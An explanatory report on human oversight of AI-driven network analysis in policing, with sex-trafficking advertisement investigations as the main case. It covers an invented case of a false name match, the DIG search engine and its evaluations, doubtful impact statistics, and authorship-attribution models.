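# Human oversight of AI network analysis in law enforcement, with trafficking investigations as the main case

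## How AI maps criminal networks, and where a person decides

Network analysis means representing people, phones, accounts or advertisements as points and the connections between them as links, then looking for groups and central figures. Police analysts once drew these charts by hand, but software now builds them from millions of records. Investigators use the results to decide whom to investigate, stop, arrest or protect.

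Sex trafficking is the use of force, fraud or coercion to make someone sell sex. It suits network analysis because traffickers advertise on public websites, and their advertisements contain phone numbers, photographs and characteristic wording. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) sorts the research into two main approaches: network analysis, which uses the connections between advertisements, and text classification, which searches single advertisements for language associated with trafficking. Investigators also have purpose-built search engines, such as DIG. The advertisements that all these tools analyze include many from people who sell sex by choice and others from scammers. Nobody has a reliable figure for the base rate, which is the share of all advertisements that involve trafficking.

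The usual safeguard against error is a person who reviews the software's output. How much that person decides depends on which questions are still undecided when they receive the file.

### From seven advertisements to a traffic stop

In an invented case, a police unit has access to 200,000 advertisements, seven of which matter here. Ads 1 to 3 give the name Mia and a phone number ending in 14. Ad 3 also gives a second number, ending in 82. Ads 4 to 6 give only the 82 number and come from a city 200 miles away. Ad 7 has neither number but shows the same photograph as ad 6. The unit also has a phone company record that names Dana Reyes as the subscriber of the 82 number, and a hotel register in which a "D. Reyes" paid for four rooms.

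The unit does not know that Dana Reyes sells sex independently and once lent Mia her phone for a week. It also does not know that the hotel guest was Daniel Reyes, a roofer lodging his crew there, or that a scammer posted ad 7 with a stolen picture.

The first step is collecting advertisements, and a person has to choose which websites to copy. That person often works outside the police. In *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level*, Freeman, Bott and colleagues (2025) describe a process they have developed at the University of Alabama since 2019 for police and charities. They explain that most of these organisations cannot collect or store the daily volume of advertisements. If a network advertises only on a site that nobody copies, it will not appear in the later analysis.

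Next, software extracts names, numbers and places from the text, following rules that an engineer wrote or a model learned. It will misread some of them. *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses* (2025) found that the usual simulations, which add random errors to a clean network, are a poor guide to the effects of these mistakes. For example, the simulations consistently inflated the network's density, while real extraction errors did not.

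The next step is entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records refer to the same person, phone or organisation. *Assessing the level of merging errors for coauthorship data* (2017) distinguishes merging errors, which treat two people as one, from splitting errors, which treat one person as two. In the invented case, a matching program compares "Dana Reyes" with "D. Reyes", gets a score above the threshold the vendor set, and merges the two records.

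Deciding which records belong to the same person is probably the most dangerous step, because wrongly merging two strangers from separate groups tends to create a false go-between, which is exactly what investigators are looking for. *Resolving Author Name Homonymy to Improve Resolution of Structures in Co-author Networks* (2011) measured this effect in a network of scientists where every identical name counted as one person. About 20% of the points in the network were wrong overall, but among points that linked one research group to another, the error rate was 68% for one type and 78% for another. Splitting one person into several identities also distorts the network. When *ALFAA* (2019) reunited the split identities of software developers, their new ranking by number of collaborators correlated at only 0.86 with the old one, and the study treats anything below 0.95 as a major disruption.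 Error rates in escort advertising data could be higher or lower, but these mistakes distort a network in the same way whatever the records are about.

Linking means choosing what counts as a connection. A shared phone number is an obvious one. Freeman and colleagues also link by text and by perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image. The code changes little when someone crops or filters the image. Linking by perceptual hash connects ad 7 to ad 6 through the stolen photograph.

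Clustering turns links into groups. The simplest rule puts two points in the same cluster if any chain of links joins them, however long. Under this rule, all seven ads and the hotel form one cluster, and only ad 3 connects the two cities. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) used shared phone numbers in this way to sort 513,705 escort advertisements into "vendor communities", which served as the ground truth for the rest of the study.

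If nothing limits the linking rule, stock phrases and stolen pictures connect unrelated people until one "giant component" holds a large share of all the data. Freeman and colleagues break it up with a classifier that estimates whether the same user wrote two texts, and they remove the links that fail. They had no large set of verified cases, so they drew the classifier's training examples from the graph itself. An earlier version of the process instead deleted whole points that lay on unusually many of the shortest paths through the network, above a percentile that its designers chose. The same advertisements can therefore yield different "organisations" depending on which filter the designers use.

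Investigators see only the clusters that the software ranks highest. Suppose it finds 900 clusters and scores each by its number of ads, its number of cities and whether it has a central figure. The unit has staff to review 20 a month, so the screen displays the top 20. The merged Reyes record connects two cities and a block of hotel rooms, and her cluster ranks fourth.

An analyst now receives a one-page lead describing Dana Reyes as a probable organiser who books rooms and moves women between cities. A lead justifies further inquiry but not, by itself, action against a person. To go further, a detective needs corroboration, meaning evidence that does not depend on the same software output. The hotel register is not corroboration, though it looks like it, because it entered the file through the name match. The one-page lead doesn't show this because it lacks provenance, the record of which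 source and which processing step produced each link.

So the detective puts Reyes's car on a watchlist. Two days later a number-plate reader alerts a patrol, and officers stop her.

The detective could have declined, but that choice covered only one name on one page. Other people and their programs had already determined which sites to copy, who counted as the same person, where the group ended and which 20 groups deserved attention.

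The method still has value. Freeman and colleagues' process can handle millions of ads in under an hour, and they report that its products have helped to identify more than 60 potential victims. (They write "potential" because convictions usually require testimony that traumatised people often cannot give.) That is a serious benefit, but the figure counts only successes. Measuring precision, the share of flagged items that are correctly flagged, also requires counting the failures, including the leads that went nowhere and people like Dana Reyes.

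### How a decision passes to the software

Silent delegation happens when a decision passes to software without anyone choosing or recording this, while a person still appears to decide. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a technical briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, explains that a recommendation often reflects a series of intermediate steps and decisions the system has already completed. If the person accepts the recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the briefing considers the whole process equivalent to an automated one. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term from the researcher Wagner, and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is deciding by itself.

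A ranking cut-off is the easiest route to miss, because it leaves nothing on the screen to disagree with. In the invented unit, the 880 clusters below the line went uninvestigated without anyone deciding that they should. Cut-offs can still be useful. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists the preselection of outputs among the things that help a reviewer, who can then concentrate on fewer cases. Its example is a hiring tool that sets aside obviously fair evaluations, so the cut-off depends on which cases need a human. The police unit's cut-off depended on staffing instead, and the unit won't learn what it is missing unless someone regularly reviews a few clusters from below the line.

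A cluster boundary has its effect when a reader treats it as a fact about the world. "The Reyes network" is a chain of links that passed a filter, and it would break apart without one borrowed phone, but the name makes it sound like something detectives discovered.

Defaults are perhaps more common. The name-matching threshold came with the product, and nobody changed it. Database entries also stay by default until somebody removes them. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) cites a state audit of CalGang, California's database of alleged gang members, that found outdated and questionable records and entries without justification.

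Lack of time can make a review meaningless, even if no one intends it. If the 20 clusters on the screen average 300 advertisements each, an analyst with one eight-hour day has under five seconds per advertisement. Disagreeing also takes longer than agreeing, because the analyst has to trace a name match back to a hotel register instead of clicking once.

The last route is the written report. An officer who types "Reyes operates across two cities and books accommodation for the women" has turned a software output into a police finding, and the next reader, perhaps a prosecutor, has no reason to suspect that it rests on a name match. Warren and colleagues warn against treating algorithmic summaries as evidence instead of as something to explore. They also mention a trial in Heber City, Utah, of a program that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings. One draft said an officer had turned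 into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing on a television in the background. Anyone would catch that error, but attaching the wrong Reyes to a hotel booking would be easy to miss because the draft would still sound plausible.

### Approving and monitoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is usually right, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit that psychologists call "learned carelessness". Anchoring is a related effect, in which a reviewer who sees the label "probable organiser" first will notice the facts that fit it. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the system's output.

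Automation bias is hard to measure from ordinary statistics. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate alone does not show bias, because flawless reviewers would also agree 95% of the time with a tool that was right 95% of the time. Measuring the bias requires knowing how often officers agreed when the tool was wrong, which experiments can test by planting errors on purpose.

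When the person acts also matters. A human in the loop must act before an output takes effect; for example, a detective must sign off each lead before anyone pursues it. A person who only monitors the system, sometimes called a human on the loop, steps in when something looks wrong, but outputs take effect in the meantime. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes real-time oversight, which catches single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which reviews results in bulk over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign.

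In Dana Reyes's case, the signature is a stronger safeguard than monitoring, because only someone looking at her file before the stop could have prevented it. But the detective sees one file at a time and can't know that, say, a third of this year's "organisers" were identified from a shared surname and an initial. A supervisor reviewing a year of leads could see that pattern and have the matching rule changed. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs both layers, plus a third for legal compliance.

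### Four conditions for effective oversight

The EDPS takes its four conditions for a reviewer from Sterz and colleagues: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. By their definition, oversight is effective when the reviewer meets all four conditions, and not otherwise. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the same definition.

**Causal power** is the ability to change the outcome. A person who can only watch lacks it, as does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores objections by default. In policing, people often get the chance to intervene too late. The EDPS gives the example of a system that picks people for arrest and search, some of whom are released once a human has assessed the case. Their release is a real correction, but they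 have already been arrested. Warren and colleagues report that in Baltimore County in October 2025, a gun-detection system mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a weapon and armed police responded. The EDPS's example of managers withholding this power comes from outside policing. In Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019, advisers could formally override the computer's classification of a job seeker, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

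**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, to see a risk and what would reduce it. In the Basque Country, police and judges use EPV-R, a scale for predicting severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how much weight to give them, and in some instances they followed the scores uncritically.

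**Self-control** means that the reviewer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines it, as does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds threats from another person, who then in effect steers the reviewer's actions. The EDPS calls this condition "agency" and describes it as being able to override the system when appropriate, which makes it hard to distinguish from causal power. The original distinction seems worth keeping, because a reviewer can have a working override and be in no state to use it. Durham Constabulary in England may be an example. From 2017 its officers used HART, a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. The officers still chose between charging a suspect and offering a rehabilitation programme, yet the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the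 tool. Sterz and colleagues suggest that learned carelessness can count as a loss of self-control. The published description does not establish whether that happened in Durham or whether the officers simply agreed with the scores.

A reviewer has **fitting intentions** when they want to reduce the risk that the review is meant to reduce. A whole police department can lack such intentions. Warren and colleagues describe how New York City's police monitored Muslim Americans' social media and community associations without evidence of wrongdoing, choosing people by religion and association. An analyst working to that brief would have had no reason to reject a link for lack of evidence of a crime, even with full power to do so and all the relevant knowledge. Performance targets can also weaken reviewers' intentions, though less dramatically. In Robodebt, Australia's automated recovery of supposed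 welfare overpayments, management rewarded the volume of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees passed them on without proper review.

According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions for moral responsibility. An officer who lacks any of them is not responsible for failing to prevent the harm, even if they signed off on the decision. Institutions tend to blame the officer anyway. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

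The definition is deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", which depends on the context. It also describes only the reviewer's position, not the results. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe, and by that test a well-placed, well-meaning officer could still fail. The two approaches fit together reasonably well for a police force, which can check the four conditions before a system goes live but can tell only from outcomes whether the review worked.

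### How far tools differ

Criminal justice agencies use many kinds of AI, which vary widely in how much they leave to a person. Warren and colleagues, researchers at RAND writing for the Council on Criminal Justice, sorted these uses by function and labelled each with its level of automation. "Fully automated" means the system acts with no human involved. "Human review required" means a person must approve before anything happens. "Decision support only" means the tool informs a person who keeps full responsibility. They also rated transparency and "equity risk", the likelihood of unequal effects on different groups. They judged equity risk from a tool's design, data and use, not from measured results.

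| Tool | Automation | Equity risk | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link analysis and network mapping | Decision support only | Medium | Explainable or partly so |
| Investigative lead generation | Decision support only | Medium | Partly explainable |
| Crime forecasting | Decision support only | High | Partly explainable or black box |
| Social media analysis | Human review required | Medium to high | Partly explainable or black box |
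| Facial recognition | Fully automated or human review | High | Black box |
| Number-plate readers | Fully automated | Medium | Explainable |
| Warrant checks | Fully automated | Medium | Explainable |

Warren and colleagues rate network analysis as medium risk, one of their lower ratings, and tag it as an aid to a person who decides. That is how agencies are supposed to use it, but the tag records only the formal arrangement, and HART was formally advisory too. Warren and colleagues recognize this problem. They rate crime forecasting as high risk although it only advises, and they observe that tools vendors call "advisory" often escape formal scrutiny despite their substantial influence.

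The tags also apply to one tool at a time, while a case passes through several. In the invented example, link analysis only suggested Dana Reyes's name to a detective. Once her car was on the watchlist, a fully automated plate reader alerted a patrol, which could not tell that the entry traced back to an initial in a hotel register.

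## The DIG search engine for trafficking advertisements

Domain-specific Insight Graphs, or DIG, is a search engine for online sex advertisements. It keeps a link from each fact to the page it came from, which the lead on Dana Reyes lacked. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) built it under Memex, a programme that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started in 2014. By January 2017 Memex had cost $67 million and involved 17 teams, as Pellerin reported in *DARPA Program Helps to Fight Human Trafficking* (2017).

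The main account of how police used DIG is *A Deployed Investigative AI Search Engine for Combating Human Trafficking* (2026) by Kejriwal, who helped develop DIG. Kejriwal knows the engineering first-hand but has a stake in the results, so they are worth checking against what other people wrote at the time.

### From web pages to a searchable graph

DIG starts with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. They look for relevant sites using a few known addresses and keywords such as "escort" and "incall". Kejriwal and Szekely (2017) explain in *An Investigative Search Engine for the Human Trafficking Domain* that the system keeps its own copies of the pages because many advertisements stay online for only a few days, while a trafficking case usually has to establish a pattern of behaviour over time.

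Other programs then extract facts from the copies. They use fixed character patterns to find phone numbers and email addresses, and statistical models trained on hand-labelled examples to pick out hair colour and ethnicity. A public database of place names helps them identify locations. Advertisers make extraction harder by deliberately misspelling words or putting phone numbers inside pictures.

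Extraction accuracy varies a lot by type of fact. *An Entity Resolution Approach to Isolate Instances of Human Trafficking Online* (Nagpal, Miller and colleagues, 2015) tested a similar tool from Carnegie Mellon University on 1,000 randomly chosen escort advertisements. Of the phone numbers the tool extracted, 99.8% were correct, and it found 99.5% of those in the advertisements. For names, the figures were 89.6% and 80.1%. A phone number is therefore a much safer basis for a link than a name, which was the basis for merging Dana Reyes with a roofer.

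The resulting graph covered three years and held more than 100 million advertisements and over two billion facts, roughly 20 per advertisement. For each fact, it recorded the saved page the fact came from and the program that extracted it. Facts from a statistical model also had a confidence estimate.

Investigators search the graph by filling in a form. If they ask for a brunette with a particular phone number, a literal search would miss an advertisement that says "brown hair", or one where the extraction program overlooked the number. DIG runs three versions of every query and combines the scores into one ranked list. One version applies all the conditions strictly, one treats them all as optional, and one looks for the words in the text. This finds more advertisements, but one near the top of the list may fail one of the conditions, and a detective who assumes the results are exact matches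 could draw the wrong conclusion.

Kejriwal and Szekely give an example in which an investigator knows only that a Hispanic woman in Chicago advertises with the words "fetish friendly" and "unrushed". The investigator browses the many advertisements that fit, picks one that looks promising and clicks on its phone number. DIG then shows a page about that number, with connected numbers and email addresses and a timeline of its use. In the version that Kejriwal, Schellenberg and Szekely demonstrated in *A Semantic Search Engine For Investigating Human Trafficking* (2017), DIG starts from the advertisement the investigator chose and assembles a list of 117, which they say would otherwise have taken months.

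### How one false link merges two groups

DIG also groups advertisements to identify vendors, its developers' term for the people who organise the selling. It links two advertisements if they share a phone number or an email address. A detective can check such a link by looking at both pages, but a link that software infers from writing style is much harder to check.

A correct phone number can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Dana Reyes, for example, did own the phone that she lent to Mia. Kejriwal and Szekely mention a more common problem. Web pages often display a customer service number, and all the pages with that number then appear to share a phone.

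Small error rates matter because one false link can merge two unrelated groups of advertisements. Suppose a police unit has 5,000 links, and 99.5% of them correctly join two advertisements from the same organiser. The other 25 are false. If one of these joins a group of 40 advertisements to an unrelated group of 60, software that merges everything connected by any chain of links will produce a single cluster of 100.

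Treating those 100 advertisements as one organisation implies that all 4,950 possible pairs belong together. Of these, 2,400 (40 × 60) combine an advertisement from the first group with one from the second, and all of them are wrong. An error rate of 0.5% among the links has therefore produced a cluster in which 48% of the implied connections are false. The other 24 false links can join other separate groups in the same way, or attach more groups to this one.

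Nagpal and colleagues used software that estimated how likely two advertisements were to come from the same source, and they had to decide how high the estimate should be before it counted as a link. They tried different cut-offs on 10,000 advertisements and tracked the size of the largest group. When the cut-off was too low, separate groups merged into extremely large ones, a problem they call a "snowball effect". They chose the final cut-off by rule of thumb.

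DIG uses random walks instead of merging everything connected. A random walk starts at one advertisement and repeatedly moves to a linked one chosen at random. If each of the 40 advertisements has 10 links inside its group, 400 possible steps stay inside and one, over the false link, leads out, so the walk will leave on about one step in 401. An algorithm that groups advertisements by where walks tend to stay will probably keep the 40 and the 60 apart, even though the false link remains in the graph.

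Kejriwal and Szekely report that this method handled customer service numbers and ran quickly on millions of advertisements. They preferred it to neural networks that might have performed better because its clusters were easier to explain to investigators. They do not report how many clusters it got wrong.

The method can also remove true links, because it relies on the number of links and cannot distinguish true links from false ones. An organiser might run operations in two cities on separate phones and once put both numbers in the same advertisement by mistake. That leaves a single connection, like the false one above, and the algorithm will tend to cut it.

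Small groups also get much less protection. In the Reyes case, ads 1 to 3 share one number and ads 3 to 6 share the other. A random walker among ads 3 to 6 would cross to ad 1 or 2 on about one step in seven, so the two cities could easily stay merged. DIG's linking rule would at least leave out the hotel register and ad 7, which has no phone number.

### The 2016 DARPA test

In the summer of 2016, DARPA tested DIG against systems from two other teams. The test used 40 questions of the kind investigators ask. Ten required a single fact, 16 required a cluster of related advertisements, and 14 required a calculation, such as the average price across a group. The teams first searched about 1.3 million pages, many of them job postings or spam. They then searched a second collection of about 4,000 pages. Experts had labelled this collection by hand to make sure it contained the answers, but the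 teams did not see the labels.

Based on human judgments, DIG's average score was above 0.6 for single facts and between 0.5 and 0.6 for clusters, and it did somewhat worse on calculations. It was the only system to score above zero on every type of question in both collections. Its mistakes included missing a name because of a one-letter difference ("Asheera" for "Asheerah") and confusing inches with centimetres in heights.

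These scores use normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which measures how close a ranked list comes to the best possible order, so they should not be read as accuracy rates. In the usual formula, a correct answer in position *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, so first place earns 1 point, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. Dividing the total by what a perfect list would earn gives a score between 0 and 1.

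Very different lists of results can score about 0.6. If only one correct page exists and the engine ranks it second, the score is 0.63, although the top result is wrong. If two correct pages exist and the engine ranks one first but misses the other, the score is 1/1.63, or 0.61, although nine of the ten results are irrelevant. An average of 0.6 can also come from ten searches of which six score perfectly and four score zero.

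Kejriwal takes the score for single facts to mean that investigators would find most of the retrieved results usable. The second of those lists shows that the score does not establish this, though it may have been true. The test also did not measure whether anyone in the advertisements was a victim, because the questions were about details such as phone numbers and prices.

DARPA ran another test that November, with 302 questions and 90,000 labelled pages. This time DIG came first in two of four categories and was competitive in the others, according to Kejriwal and Szekely. Both tests are now ten years old and are a poor guide to what current software can do, but they show that DIG worked well enough in 2016 to be worth trying on real cases. Its developers used the results to make that argument.

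### Why investigators wanted help with the leads they had

DIG's developers originally planned to calculate risk scores and generate leads automatically. Wade Shen, who ran Memex for DARPA, likewise told Pellerin that the idea was to generate leads so that investigators would not have to sift through millions of advertisements. But people in the field told the developers that there were already plenty of leads. Kejriwal writes that the hard part was investigating and corroborating them efficiently, so the team changed its priorities.

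That answer fits the way cases usually begin. According to Kejriwal and Szekely, the first lead is usually something like a tip-off, and few officers are available to follow it up. A risk score gives those officers another name to investigate but no more evidence about the names they already have.

Prosecutors also needed evidence to corroborate a traumatised victim's testimony or sometimes to replace it, as Cyrus Vance, then Manhattan's district attorney, explained in Scientific American's *Human Traffickers Caught on Hidden Internet* (2015). Unlike a risk score, an old advertisement with a suspect's phone number on it can serve that purpose.

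An old advertisement can support a lead only if the lead came from another source. If a woman tells police that a man advertised her in three cities, saved advertisements from those cities with his phone number corroborate her statement. The same advertisements add no support if DIG raised the suspicion by linking them, because the suspicion is already based on them.

A 2014 Manhattan case followed the first pattern. According to USC Viterbi Magazine's *Breaking the Cycle of Victimization*, undercover officers arrested an 18-year-old, "Flora", who described how Froilan Rosado recruited and controlled girls and women. Investigators then searched Rosado's advertisements with an early version of DIG and another Memex tool, TellFinder, and identified more victims. Rosado was sentenced to 7 to 14 years.

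Other agencies had similar needs. Daggett, Waugh and colleagues interviewed more than 35 organisations for *The Human Trafficking Technology Roadmap* (2019), written for the US Department of Homeland Security. Their high-priority recommendations included automating time-consuming analysis and improving the analysis of call records. They expected only an incremental benefit from monitoring the internet for signs that someone was vulnerable.

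There is a serious case for searching without a tip-off, though. In *Human Trafficking Network Investigations*, Meyer (a former Memex project manager) and Shelley argue that police who wait for reports see only local fragments of large networks. They describe an investigation that began with one San Francisco advertisement containing two phone numbers. Analysts used the Memex database to connect it to 350,000 other advertisements and 55 websites. Two years after the analysts gave their work to a federal agency, prosecutors indicted seven people. The indictments covered 58 cities, about half of which the analysts had already identified.

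This is good evidence that a proactive search can lead to a real case. It also took a lot of human work. Analysts classified many of the images and phrases by hand, and investigators gathered separate evidence through undercover operations and closed records before the indictments. Meyer and Shelley describe one success and do not say how many other promising advertisements failed to produce a case.

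Meyer and Shelley's reasoning is weaker where they count deceptive photographs as a sign of trafficking. The women who arrived at appointments did not match the photographs, but this deceived the customers, not the women. A borrowed picture of a lingerie model does not show that anyone forced, defrauded or coerced the person selling sex.

### Why they checked the original page

In 2017 Kejriwal and Szekely reported on a usability study with eight specialists from four US states, all from offices that investigate or prosecute crimes such as trafficking. Each specialist had 30 minutes for each of eight lead generation questions and 15 minutes for each of eight lead investigation questions. The specialists wanted to be able to check the source page even if the software found more than 90% of the available facts and more than 90% of the facts it extracted were correct.

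It was sensible to want this, because at 90% precision one fact in ten is wrong, and a detective about to knock on a door needs to know whether one particular fact is right. The detective can look at the saved page to see whether the software misread a digit or picked up a website's helpline. The advertisement is often offline by then, so DIG's copy may be the only way to check.

Anyone who opened the saved pages in Dana Reyes's case would have seen that only ad 3 connected the two cities, but not that she had lent someone her phone. Checking a source can catch errors in reading the page, but finding out why two people used the same number takes evidence from outside the system, such as a phone record or an interview. Nobody would have time to open the page behind each of 350,000 advertisements.

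### Agencies, dates and prosecutions

Kejriwal writes that more than 200 US law enforcement agencies used DIG for over five years before the COVID-19 pandemic, which would mean they started by early 2015. But Kejriwal also writes in the same paper that a New York trafficking unit began distributing DIG to more than 200 agencies in 2018, about two years before the pandemic.

Earlier sources don't resolve this. According to USC Viterbi Magazine, the DIG project began in 2015. In January 2017 Pellerin reported that "more than 33 agencies" were using Memex tools of any kind, but later that year Kejriwal and colleagues wrote that over 200 were already using DIG. Perhaps the five years include trials of early versions, and 2018 marks a formal handover. Even then, the five-year figure could apply only to the first few users. It is also unclear from the sources whether "using" DIG meant searching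 it every day or having an account.

Kejriwal also credits DIG and other Memex tools with at least six successful trafficking prosecutions. The best-known is a Manhattan case in which a woman fell from a sixth-floor window in November 2012 while escaping from her captors. The main sentence, 50 years to life, came in about 2014, according to Scientific American. Prosecutors confirmed that Memex tools helped to secure the conviction, so the benefit seems real, but it came well before the 2018 distribution of DIG. Another example, a 97-year sentence in California, also predates 2018, since Kejriwal and colleagues cited it in 2017.

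Shen gave higher figures, crediting Memex tools with more than 300 investigations and 18 felony convictions, according to USC Viterbi Magazine. These totals cover the whole programme and do not show how many of the cases would have failed without it. A single case can be judged by what the search contributed. In Rosado's case, the search was valuable because it led investigators to further victims.

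### The rise from under 1% to over 60%

Kejriwal cites data from the trafficking unit in New York showing that arrests of sex workers fell substantially, while the share of cases later investigated as trafficking rose from less than 1% to more than 60%. Kejriwal's abstract on the USC institute's website gives the same percentages for "trafficking-related arrests", which is a different measure from investigations. Neither version gives the years or the number of cases.

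Without those numbers, the percentages could mean very little. Suppose police make 1,000 prostitution arrests in a year and investigate nine of them as trafficking, which is 0.9%. If some years later they make only 15 such arrests and again investigate nine, the share rises to 60% even though the number of investigations hasn't changed.

Prostitution arrests in New York fell for reasons unrelated to software. In Manhattan they dropped by about a quarter from 2010 to 2011, before Memex existed, according to *Prosecutors focus on pimps and clients instead of women* (2012), a news report republished by Prostitution Research & Education. Documented's *Despite Reforms, Sex Workers in New York Still Live in Fear of Arrest* (2023) reports that there were only 12 arrests by 2022, after the district attorney's office had promised to stop prosecuting these cases. That was after DIG's main period of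 use, but it shows how far policy alone can reduce arrests.

Other factors could also have increased the number of trafficking investigations. Vance (2018) told Congress that the Manhattan unit, created in 2014, had its own social worker, forensic accountant and data engineer, and that the office worked with banks to spot suspicious payments. DNAinfo (2017) reported that in early 2017 the city's police were adding 25 detectives to investigate sex trafficking and had opened a 24-hour hotline.

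Vance's testimony also provides a rough check on the 60% figure. In 2017 the office used Memex to screen more than 6,000 arrests for signs of trafficking. It also used Memex in all 271 of its trafficking investigations, and there were six new sex trafficking indictments. If 60% of the screened arrests had become trafficking investigations, there would have been at least 3,600, so the percentage must come from a different year or a different set of cases.

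An uncontrolled before-and-after figure like this one can show that an office changed how it handled cases, but not how much of the change was due to DIG, because new staff, new policies and new software arrived at around the same time. The drop in arrests of people selling sex may have benefited them, whatever caused it.

If agencies received DIG at different times, researchers could have tested it better by comparing agencies that had it with those still waiting, using the same definitions and actual case numbers. Daggett and colleagues recommended in 2019 that the government use statistical methods to measure the effects of anti-trafficking work, though they expected this to take a long time. Neither Kejriwal nor Vance says how many searches pointed police to the wrong person.

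## Linking advertisements by writing style and predicted risk

Investigators can confirm a shared phone number in DIG by rereading the saved advertisements, but that isn't enough to verify the output of systems that identify a possible common author for two advertisements or score a business as probably illicit.

Researchers build such systems because many advertisements contain no phone number that software can extract. *IDTraffickers* (Saxena, Van Dijck and colleagues, 2023) examines 513,705 escort advertisements from Backpage, an American classified advertising website that has since closed. Only 202,439 of them had a phone number (39%, though the paper gives 37%). Linking advertisements only by shared phone numbers would leave the other 311,266 unconnected.

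### How software proposes a common author

Authorship attribution uses a text's style to infer who wrote it. A language model turns each advertisement into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training adjusts the model so that texts by the same author get similar vectors. Spelling, punctuation, emojis and favourite phrases can all affect the numbers, but no single number stands for any one of these features.

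The software then compares vectors, usually by cosine similarity. It multiplies the numbers in the same position in two vectors, adds the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Suppose three advertisements have vectors of only two numbers each: A is (3, 4), B is (4, 3) and C is (5, 0). Each vector has length 5. The similarity of A and B is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5), or 0.96. It is 0.8 for B and C, and 0.6 for A and C.

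Next, someone chooses a similarity threshold. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, Saxena's doctoral thesis, proposed treating seller accounts on darknet markets as having the same owner if their similarity is 0.8 or higher. That rule would link A to B and B to C, but not A to C. If the software then merges all accounts connected by a chain of links, A and C end up in the same cluster even though their similarity is below the threshold.

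The reasoning is weakest in the last step, which treats the proposed author as an organiser. A woman with little English may ask a friend to write her advertisement, and the friend may do the same for five others who work independently. People also copy advertisements that seem to bring in customers. The thesis reports such copying on the darknet, where different sellers posted similar texts. It also lists AI-generated text as a limitation of the method. This problem has probably grown since the Backpage advertisements were posted in 2015 and 2016, years before ChatGPT.

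### What the IDTraffickers scores measure

Saxena and colleagues had no advertisements with a known author, so they treated each group of advertisements connected by phone numbers as the work of one "vendor". They dropped vendors with fewer than five advertisements, which left 87,595 advertisements and 5,244 vendors. They masked the phone numbers so that the model couldn't link advertisements by matching digits.

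The model was trained on three quarters of the advertisements, then tested on identifying the vendors behind others not used in training. It scored 0.87 on macro-F1, which accounts for both wrong and missed matches and gives every vendor equal weight. In a second test, software ranked the training advertisements by their similarity to each test advertisement. For a vendor with ten training advertisements, the score was the share of the top ten results that belonged to that vendor. The average score was 0.89, compared with 0.16 for the same model before it was trained on escort advertisements.

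That is a large improvement, and it shows that the text contains patterns associated with particular phone numbers. Police would face a harder task, though. Every test advertisement came from a vendor whose other advertisements were in the model's training data. Each had a phone number, while the method is meant for advertisements without one. The second score also depends on knowing how many advertisements the vendor posted, which a detective doesn't know. A similarity search returns the nearest advertisements even if the author never posted another.

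The number of comparisons is also a problem. Checking each of the 311,266 advertisements without a number against every other one takes about 48 billion comparisons. If only one in a million produced a false match, there would be about 48,000 false links.

The thesis also used a second dataset, MATCHED, which has 27,619 texts and 55,115 photographs from seven cities. The photographs let the model use recurring backgrounds and poses as well as wording. The model was trained on advertisements from the South and tested on advertisements from the Midwest, West and Northeast. Many vendors advertised in several regions, so some appeared in both the training and test data. According to the thesis, a proper test would need advertisements from a different website.

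A detective might check a match by having the software highlight the words behind it, as Saxena and colleagues tried. In one correct match, the signs of a common author included the vendor's habit of typing "@" and "/" before the digits of the phone number. The masking had hidden the digits but not the punctuation around them. An advertisement without a phone number would lack that clue.

In one wrong match, both vendors used long rows of question marks and mentioned Japanese services. The researchers suggest that the two may be one vendor with two phone numbers. They could just as well be two businesses that offer the same thing and punctuate similarly, and the highlighted words don't show which explanation is right. The researchers also warn that different highlighting methods often give conflicting results.

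### Labels when nobody knows the answer

When phone numbers stand in for authors, a model can score well by reproducing the errors this causes. In the invented case, Mia borrowed Dana Reyes's phone for a week, so ad 3 carries both numbers and the phone rule treats the two women as one vendor. A model that correctly told their writing apart would score lower than one that confused them.

Risk scores need labels showing whether an advertisement involves trafficking, and these are even harder to obtain. Hundman, Kejriwal and colleagues, who worked on this problem in the Memex programme, point out in *Always Lurking* (2017) that even a person reading the advertisement cannot validate such a score without a real-world investigation.

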